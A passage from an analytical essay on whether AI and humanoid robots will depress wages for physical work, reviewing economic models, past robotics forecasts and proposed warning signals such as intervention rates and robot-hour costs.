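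Smith also thinks that cheaper AI does not weaken the argument, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. But if companies could build more computing capacity cheaply, they would keep building until the last unit earned little more than it cost. In the example, once that amount of computing cost less than $800, a patient would do better with the AI even if the human doctor worked for free. The shortage of robots would last only until factories caught up, perhaps a decade or two.

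Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy moving toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In their model, production needs many tasks, and extra output from one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Machines take over the simplest tasks first. As long as machines are plentiful, the tasks that only people can do limit total output, and they pay well. If tasks become automatable faster than machines are built, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until their work is worth no more than a machine's. With the model's starting stock of machines, this happens when about 82% of tasks are automatable.

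Their simulations differ mainly in how many tasks remain for people, and for how long:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
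| Burst of automation | Many tasks early, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the paper's settings, "collapse" means that the wage falls to a little over a third of its starting level, not to zero. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10% of income, wages reach the floor after 25 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. When they let machines do research, faster technical progress can push wages back up.

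Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, but not about workers' share of income. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and that AI can control whatever machines a physical job needs. A person then earns the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. As computing power grows, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their average wage never falls below its level before AGI. If it did, some of them could earn more by leaving and producing things together in the old way.

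That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. Real workers also need buildings, tools and land, and a group that left would have to compete with AI's owners for them. Korinek and Suh's model has the same guarantee. Its wage floor equals what people would earn with no machines, which is only a third of what they earned at the start. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other resources are limited, but expects AI to expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it did not, combined income from wages and land would rise, which would help people who own land.

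Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects these limits to win in the end. Barnett treats AI systems as extra workers in a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. If labour, machines and buildings all grow n-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ, where c is land's share. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage unless technology doubles productivity.

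Barnett thinks technology might keep up for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, human wages have no natural floor. Without AI, wages below subsistence would shrink the workforce until pay recovered, but AI workers need only their running costs, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

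Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Others who have read the same literature disagree. On a podcast published by Empiricrafting, one host gave a 70% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today, and moved to 71% after discussing Restrepo's paper. Nobody has data from an economy with AGI, so all these odds are judgements about which assumptions will hold.

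Cheaper robot time would threaten people's physical work sooner than shortages of land and energy would. Robots would become cheap once factories had built enough of them, while the shortages would come only after the economy had grown many times over.

### Workers and horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, and tractors still replaced nearly all of them on American farms. Wassily Leontief, who developed the input-output tables that Binder uses, thought the same could happen to workers. In a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Leontief argues that a displaced worker is no more certain to find other work than a displaced horse was. Accepting lower wages might delay workers' replacement, just as cutting horses' oats could have delayed the switch to tractors, but only for a while, because tractors could keep improving and rations could be cut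 only so far. A 2016 newspaper column, *Jobs threatened by machines*, reported that most economists still rejected the analogy.

Some object that workers are more versatile than horses. According to the economist John Horton, horses did only one thing, while low-paid jobs now mix physical, mental and emotional skills, and people who lose one such job can move to many others. This argument worked well for the tractor and the automatic telephone switch, but it is weaker for a general-purpose robot, which could also take the jobs they move to. Few robots can yet do one whole job, however.

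Similarly, Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects that the comparison with horses assumes AI will become a perfect substitute for people, which is the point in dispute. Korinek and Suh's model partly supports Albrecht, because a few tasks that machines cannot do can keep wages rising. But in their fast scenarios, wages collapse while some of those tasks remain.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* defends the analogy but concedes another difference, that AI could lower people's cost of living more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse. Workers whose wages fell by half would be no worse off if prices fell by more. In the cleaner's case, the welds became cheaper but the bedroom did not, so the outcome would depend largely on the prices of housing and food.

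Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses*, point out that people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote and revolt. They suggest that a "robot dividend" could work like the yearly payment Alaska makes to residents from its oil fund, which was $1,884 in 2014. Leontief joked that horses would have fared better with votes, and recommended shorter working hours and payments to top up wages. These measures address lost income but would not make human work more valuable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, through income from investments and other sources. That depends on who owns the investments. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing.

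### Better AI at the desk, people doing the lifting

AI may well overtake people at desk work years before robots can do most manual work. People would then have the comparative advantage in physical work, which might pay unusually well.

Forethought calls this stage AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, give them advice as they worked and reorganize whole factories around what it learned. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold:

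| Source of the gain | Increase | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Desk workers switch to manual jobs |

The tenfold figure is probably too high for the first few years. Top firms may be more productive because they have better machines, products or locations, which other firms cannot get from advice. A bricklayer who works twice as fast also needs twice as many bricks. People can also quit, or refuse to be supervised by camera all day. Forethought expects the stage to end when workers reach their natural limits and further demand pays for robots.

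Binder expects building robots to cause a similar surge. If investors rushed to build automated factories, they would bid against one another for construction workers and machinery. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. But physical goods would also become more expensive at first, which would offset part of any pay rise.

The most detailed wage figures for this stage come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's desk work by 2030. The table compares wages then with what they would have been without AI:

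| Scenario for 2030 | Desk occupations | All other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| Substantial | −0.3% | +5.9% |
| Extreme | −11.5% | +33.6% |

Wages for electricians and builders rise because AI makes desk work cheaper, leaving their work as the scarce part of production. Displaced desk workers could push those wages back down by moving into these jobs, but in the extreme scenario they find it very hard to change occupation, and unemployment among all desk workers reaches nearly 18%. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI.

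### Would rising manual wages be a false reassurance?

If plumbers' pay rose by a third as AI advanced, that would show that physical work was scarce at the time, but not whether capable robots were three years away or thirty. Korinek, Jones and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their model, and say this is largely why they stop at 2030. In the scenarios where Korinek and Suh follow automation to completion, wages rise before they collapse.

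Higher wages would also lead companies to adopt robots sooner. In the earlier packing example, a worker costs 25 cents a box, and a robot has to pack 95% of boxes correctly to be worth using. If the worker's pay rises by 33.6%, the robot needs to pack only 92.9% correctly. With success rates rising by one percentage point a year, warehouses would buy robots about two years sooner. Higher farm wages had a similar effect on the adoption of tractors.

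Eight years at 33.6% above the usual wage would still add up to about 2.7 years' extra pay, a good outcome for a 58-year-old electrician. A 20-year-old who chose an apprenticeship because of the same wages would be taking a much larger risk.

Wages would probably fall gradually as more robots were built, not as soon as robots could do the work. Korinek and Suh examine a case in which newly automated tasks need special equipment that nobody has built yet. The first machines are so scarce that their owners can charge as much as the workers they compete with. Wages then decline as more machines arrive. Once machines do all of those tasks, wages can recover if enough other tasks are left.

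Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about computing power. Wages adjust smoothly when computing capacity is the limit, but can drop suddenly when capacity is already abundant and only the right software is missing. Both patterns are possible for robots. If a good control policy arrived when there were only tens of thousands of humanoids, manual wages would take years to fall. If companies had already sold millions of robots for simpler jobs, one software update could make those wages fall within months.

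### What could keep physical work in human hands

Even a small amount of protected work could keep wages up. In Korinek and Suh's model, if people permanently kept 5% of tasks, wages would stay above the floor once there were about four times as many machines per worker as at the start, because the human tasks would again limit output. This assumes that anybody can do the protected tasks. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority earns ever more and everyone else's wages fall to the floor.

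Law is the most direct protection. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges. They also calculate that if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, wages in their 20-year scenario would grow steadily instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have had. Binder doubts that bans on robots would last, because neighbouring states would grow rich on robot factories. This applies less to services. A care home can't send its residents to another state to be bathed, so a rule that a person must bathe them could last much longer than a similar rule for making steel.

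Customers may also prefer people to robots. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human work to last, and give bars, coaching and live sport as examples. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the "relational sector" is one candidate for what stays scarce. Even a weak preference could be enough to maintain workers' total pay. Workers in the United States now receive about 60% of national income, so if the economy grew tenfold and people spent 6% of their income on human work, total pay would be the same as today.

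But much physical work happens out of sight. Hotel guests rarely meet the person who cleans their room, and in the example they would choose between paying $25 and 25 cents. Restrepo doubts that the preference would hold even in medicine. He asks whether parents would deny a sick child a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

Safety rules could keep robots out of hospitals and homes for some years, especially walking robots that can fall on people. These rules protect people's jobs only while people are safer than robots. Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and if robots became similarly better at lifting patients, safety would become a reason to prefer them to human carers. Korinek and Suh expect some jobs reserved for people to disappear for this reason, as the gap in quality becomes hard to defend.

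The cost of setting up a robot protects people's advantage in small, irregular jobs, such as mending a gate or clearing a flooded cellar, but only until robot policies generalize well. Someone would still have to bring the robot to the house, but a plumber has to travel too, and a family that owned a robot would avoid the trip. Even slow robots could compete. At a dollar an hour, a robot that took 20 hours to mend the gate would cost $20, less than most people would charge for a visit.

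## What signals would give warning, and how early?

A school-leaver deciding whether to train as a plumber would want several years' notice before a robot could fix pipes for a few dollars an hour. Forecasts that give specific dates have so far provided poor warning. Measurements of robots at work would provide better warning, but companies publish few of them.

### How accurate were past forecasts?

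In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, three of them physical. About 30 people answered on each. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, calculated when the group as a whole gave each one an even chance:

| Milestone | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker | 2022 | Not met, mainly because robots are slow |
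| Build any Lego set from its instructions, with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | Very probably not met |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | Nearly met in April 2026 |

The researchers expected laundry to come first and the race last, but the race came first. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), a humanoid made by the Chinese company Honor won a Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, steering itself. The human record is 57:20. At its average pace, the robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, over half a minute faster than any person has. Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026) notes that only six of the 21 robots in the previous year's race finished.

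According to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of 14 robot tasks for Epoch AI, moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because small errors rarely matter, the robot does not have to manage contact with objects, and skills learned in simulation carry over well. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. In February, Rivière and Denain found that robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure took about five times as long as a person to fold simple items such as towels, and that Physical Intelligence's took at least ten times as long on jeans. Dyna's robots reached roughly 60% of human speed, but they were folding napkins.

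The researchers were forecasting when each task would become feasible. A later version of the survey defined that as when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Folding laundry at human speed could therefore have become feasible without any lab doing it, but that is hard to believe because several well-funded companies have worked on the task for years.

Later surveys were mixed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected robots to do laundry by about 2029 and gave even odds that they would assemble IKEA furniture by about 2025. Rivière and Denain still place furniture assembly at the earliest research stage, because the closest robot positions planks while a person does the screwing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared answers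 from 2022 and 2023. The forecast for the race had moved about three and a half years earlier, while those for laundry and Lego had hardly moved. The change in the race forecast was a correct warning, about three years ahead, but only for running. The same respondents expected robots to be able to wire a new house by about 2040.

### Brooks, the companies and the "one nine" claim

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored it every year since. Most say something will happen no earlier than a given year. He predicted that robots able to help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not arrive before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in August 2026, Brooks counted this prediction as correct ahead of its date because nobody had shown a robot that could reliably do even one of those tasks. He gave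 the same verdict on robots that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door. He also predicted that no lab would demonstrate before 2026 a robot able to get around almost any American home, and none has.

Brooks's record on "no earlier than" forecasts is good, but such a record is fairly easy to achieve. These forecasts can fail only if something happens early, so a forecaster who wrote 2100 beside everything would have a perfect score until one of those things happened. Brooks is also his own judge. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any start and end point. Waymo comes close to that now, but he does not count its cars as truly driverless because remote staff help them. His record supports scepticism about early dates but offers little help in recognizing when a capability has arrived.

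In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits to one large error in the other direction. He did not foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. The total rose from 46 when he made his list to 582 by January 2026, growing 38% a year for eight years. A sceptic who is right about when a machine will work can still underestimate how fast its use will spread afterwards.

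Companies' forecasts are much less accurate, and nearly always too optimistic. Ford never delivered the driverless car it planned for 2021, and AgiBot's shipments are well behind its target for this year. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid company who said that humanoid robots would be in 10% of American households, about 13 million homes, by 2030. If worldwide shipments kept tripling every year through 2030, they would total roughly seven million, which would be too few even if every robot went to an American home.

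Early in 2026 Jacob Rintamaki, who writes a newsletter on technology, argued in *The One Nine Thesis* that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed, with at least 90% reliability across general tasks in the real world. With less than four weeks left, no published test result comes close. Figure's robot finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, Physical Intelligence reports 60 to 80% success on new tasks, and both companies' robots work slowly. Rintamaki conceded that the tests available to measure such performance were primitive.

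Robot training data has grown even faster than Rintamaki expected. The robot maker 1X had trained a model with 900 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint, and he thought developers could increase such data more than a hundredfold within the year. Dyna Robotics has since trained on over a million hours. Reliability has not improved as quickly, so growth in data is a poor substitute for measuring what robots can do.

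### What forecasters expect now

In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). In October 2025 they had given 42 to 45%. The rise is large, but the question does not require the robot to work reliably, and Unitree already sells a humanoid for under $20,000.

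Forecasts are later for robots that must be reliable. On a Metaculus page from October 2025, the median date for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with a likely range from 2029 to 2038. A robot that could build with Lego as well as a kindergarten pupil was forecast for March 2027, and one that could change a nappy for July 2041. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* a 67% chance in January 2025 and 49% that December.

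Metaculus users expected Tesla's humanoids to reach American consumers in May 2029 and gave an 18% chance that Tesla would be mass-producing them by the end of 2027. The 23 people who answered Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.5 million humanoids to be sold for housework before 2031. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robots* (2026) forecasts that a mass market is at least a decade away and that factories and warehouses will adopt humanoids first.

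These dates differ by less than they seem to because they describe different things. A cheap robot that learns from video could be on sale years before a dependable one. Nobody, including these forecasters, has a strong record of forecasting robot handling yet.

### Eight signals, from earliest to latest

The table shows estimates of how much notice each signal would give before about ten million general-purpose robots were at work. If each did the work of two people, they would replace roughly 3% of the workforce of the rich countries, enough to show in national statistics.

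| Signal | Latest reading | Level that would matter | Likely notice | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen places: whole jobs finished in buildings absent from the training data | 56% on three chores in 30 homes | Over 90%, in homes that outsiders choose | 5–10 years | Tidy homes and easy chores |
| Data per new task: hours of recording before a robot can do a new job | Under 9 hours, for about 52% success | Under 1 hour, for 95% success | 5–10 years | Companies quote hours without success rates |
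| Range of tasks: jobs one robot does for one customer without an engineer's visit | No published figure, usually one | Ten or more | 4–9 years | Near-identical jobs count as different ones |
| Intervention rate: how much of a full shift needs human help | 3.6% for packing orders | Under 1%, at many sites and jobs | 4–9 years | One good shift, or help nobody counts |
| Cost per useful robot-hour: all costs, divided by the hours of human work done | No published figure, one maker estimates payback in 18 months | Half the local wage | 4–8 years | Omits remote staff and set-up |
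| Repeat orders: share of sales to customers who already use the robot | No published figure | Most sales, without subsidy | 3–7 years | Orders from investors or state firms |
| Actuator capacity: joint parts that factories can make in a year | Gears for about 500,000 humanoids | Enough for 5 million | 2–3 years | Other machines use the same parts |
| Hiring and pay in jobs that robots could do | No clear national effect | New hires fall for two years while similar jobs hold steady | A year or less | AI raises manual pay first |

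These warning times are rough estimates. Going from 100,000 working robots to ten million takes between six and seven doublings, or about seven years at one doubling a year. It would take three to four years in Denain and Rivière's plausible case, in which a surge in demand brings production to between five and ten million robots a year within three years. Signals about software come earlier because companies still have to turn a good control policy into a product and find buyers.

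These warning periods assume that few capable robots exist when the software becomes good enough. If ten million robots were already doing simpler jobs, the signals in the top rows of the table might give a year's warning or less.

### How much help robots need

The best figures on robots at work come from customers of Physical Intelligence, which published accounts by two of them in February (Physical Intelligence, 2026). One of them, Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in American warehouses, reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Ultra does not define autonomy, but if it means the share of time the robots worked without help, a person had to help for about 17 minutes in eight hours.

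On that reading, one remote worker could in principle look after 28 robots, but calls for help overlap. If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time in a group of 10, 16% in a group of 20 and 27% in a group of 28. A warehouse might accept those delays because a stuck packing robot can wait, but a robot supporting a patient's weight cannot.

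The other customer, Weave, folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to its pretraining data, interventions per load halved and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. But Weave measured the gain on its own robots, so the result, like that of Liu and colleagues, does not show whether one customer's recordings help another customer's robots.

The figures are even better for narrower jobs. According to Rivière and Denain, Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that in a trial at an electronics manufacturer, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for cars, that run shows with 95% confidence that the error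 rate is below about 0.13%, but only for one job at one plant, on a shift the company chose to report.

Remote help is only part of the help robots get, so a fair count also has to include every time a person touches the machine. Brooks considers the intervention rate the key measure for driverless cars because it determines whether they make money. His own company, Robust AI, has robots in warehouses and factories with no remote staff, but any nearby worker can take hold of one and redirect it.

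### Data per task, range and scales of autonomy

A robot that can learn a new job from an hour of recordings, rather than a month of them, can enter more markets. The amount of data needed is informative only alongside the success rate. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of the household challenges on Benjie Holson's list, but its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. Google DeepMind needed 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe with 70% success, and 3,000 for a messier version of the task with 40% success. Skild AI says it taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of demonstrations, but has released little footage.

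No company publishes how many jobs each of its robots does. Rivière and Denain's review is the nearest substitute, since it places tasks on a five-stage scale of readiness:

| Stage | Handling objects | Mostly moving around |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | – |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish | – |
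| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | – |
| Pilot deployment | – | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses | Inspecting things underwater |

Only one of the 11 handling tasks had reached ordinary commercial use, and for that task a company can design the building around the robot. A task moving from pilot to production would be a strong signal, but the stages are so wide that a task can improve a lot without changing stage. Figure's test in 30 homes was one of the year's main advances, but it would not have moved bedroom tidying, because that task was already in the middle row.

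SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, sorts robots by the kind of work they can do. Its five levels are, in order, scripted motion, picking and placing, moving around, low-skilled handling, and tasks that depend on sensing force. This is a plausible order for the abilities to arrive, with plumbing and gear assembly near the end. The levels don't measure how often a robot needs help or how many places it works in, so a company could reach the top level in a single laboratory.

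### Cost and repeat orders

A robot's price is only part of what its work costs. Suppose a $30,000 robot lasts three years and works 6,000 hours a year, which comes to $1.67 an hour. A remote helper who earns $25 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $2.50 an hour for each. If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, an hour's worth of human work costs $16.67. That would rise to $107 if each robot needed its own helper, or fall to $4.17 if the robots worked at full human speed with one helper for ten. Starting from $16.67, halving the robot's price would save $3.33, while doubling its speed would save $8.33.

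Rivière and Denain found that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people. Speed matters less in homes, where a robot can work while the owner is out. They estimate that robots able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market even at around $20,000.

The closest thing to a published cost comes from Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots separate pieces of fabric for sewing. Xinhua reports that they succeed 97% of the time, and that Aitu expects one to pay for itself in about 18 months. That applies to a single product category and fabric type. The same robot would pay for itself sooner in a country where sewing workers earn more, so its cost has to be compared with local wages. Other figures are scarce, and ABI Research says that suppliers find it very hard to calculate the return for prospective customers.

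A repeat order is better evidence than any supplier's estimate, because the buyer has already seen the robot fail. Ultra says it is scaling toward hundreds of deployments but does not say how many are repeat orders. Repeat orders are harder to interpret in China, where two government bodies want industry to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of the year. A state-owned factory there may order more robots because the first ones worked, or because the government wants it to.

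### Why pay and employment come last

Robots cannot lower pay across an occupation until there are many of them, and employers have several ways to absorb the early ones. The general manager of Aitu told Xinhua that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. A factory that fills vacancies with robots lays nobody off, so unemployment does not rise. AI that automates desk work could also hide the effect of robots by pushing up manual wages, as in the scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues.

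Hiring should change before pay does. When tractors arrived, horse breeders stopped breeding long before the horses disappeared, and the average horse grew older. The equivalent signs in a trade would be fewer apprentices and a rising average age. These signs can mislead, because a trade also ages when young people avoid it for other reasons, as they seem to in Chinese garment factories.

Pay statistics may give no warning in a single town, as when AT&T switched a city to dial telephones. The useful signal was the company's plan to convert the exchange, made before any operator lost her job.

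### Three kinds of false alarm

Demonstration videos mislead because the company chooses the task, the room and the attempt. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. Roboticists were unimpressed because sprinting is the easy part of the problem, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). Other videos speed up slow robots by as much as ten times or hide the person controlling them. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) notes that some of the robots were remotely controlled. In 2019 a carmaker and a robotics company released a film of a humanoid climbing out of a van and delivering a parcel. Brooks says that robots are hardly closer to doing this today.

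A video deserves more weight if it is long and uncut, shows the failures and takes place somewhere the company did not prepare. Figure's hour-long recording of a robot sorting packages met the first of these conditions. It also showed that the robot worked at about a quarter of a person's speed.

The enterprise-grade share of humanoid shipments is a better signal than the total, which could triple again without any more useful work getting done. ABI Research classes only 4% of the humanoids shipped in 2025 as enterprise-grade, meaning built to earn a return for a business. The rest were cheaper models, mostly for laboratories, teaching and entertainment. In ABI's most likely scenario, the enterprise share rises to 83% by 2036.

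Subsidised pilots become informative only when the subsidy stops, because until then they show just that somebody wanted to try a robot, and customers can end them at little cost. Xinhua expects adoption to advance one workstation at a time, and Aitu's manager thinks companies will test robots on single processes from 2026 to 2028, then combine several tasks between 2028 and 2030. If so, the number of pilots would grow over the next two years whether progress is slow or fast.

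### Would these signals have worked before?

Aeroplane range and rocket speed were the useful measures for anticipating the 1919 flight across the Atlantic and the intercontinental missile, respectively. The record for the fastest Atlantic crossing gave no warning of either.

The range of tasks a tractor could do was the right warning signal. The general-purpose Farmall went on sale about ten years before tractors supplied half the pulling power on American farms.

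For tomato pickers, the warning signs were a working harvester on sale by 1961 and a debate in Congress about the supply of Mexican workers. Together they gave three to five years' notice, though farmers were still surprised.

Automatic telephone switches matched human operators on speed and errors by the late 1910s, decades before most of the network converted. Their performance was an early signal of the change nationally, but an operator in a particular town could not use it to predict when her exchange would close.

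For driverless cars, the real signal came in 2020, when Waymo opened a public service with nobody at the wheel, about five years before rides reached 250,000 a week. Executives' promises, from 2012 onwards, were false alarms.

A list of signals like this one would not have given warning of the atomic bomb, because there was no earlier version to measure. A robot company could surprise people in the same way by keeping a much better control policy secret until it was ready to sell, though it could not hide the factories needed to build millions of robots.

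### Readings that nobody publishes

Robot companies know how often people step in to help their machines, because they employ the helpers. They publish the figure when it makes them look good, and each company defines it differently. California already requires driverless-car companies to report remote assistance, which is how Hubbard could count the cases. Workplace safety regulators could ask companies whose robots work around people to report remote assistance too, along with help from workers on site.

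Measuring how well robots work in unseen places requires a tester who chooses the places. The universities behind RoboArena do this for a fixed robot arm and could do it for walking robots if manufacturers lent them some. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing could also provide such a test. This year 666 teams brought 2,056 robots, and some events simulated work in warehouses, hotels and homes. If the organizers used rooms that no team had seen and published every attempt, they would have the largest comparison of its kind.

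The International Federation of Robotics already collects sales figures from manufacturers every year. It could also ask them how many robots went to existing customers and how many different jobs each robot does.

Companies guard their costs more closely than any other figure, but rental prices can serve as a substitute. 1X offers its Neo humanoid for $500 a month, or about $4 an hour if the robot works four hours a day. The supplier has to pay for repairs and remote helpers, so a low price that lasts several years would show that those costs are low too, although in the first year investors may be covering them.

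Statistics offices could do the same for the last row of the table. They already record pay and hiring by occupation. If they also asked about robot hours in their business surveys, economists could compare workplaces that use robots with similar ones that do not.
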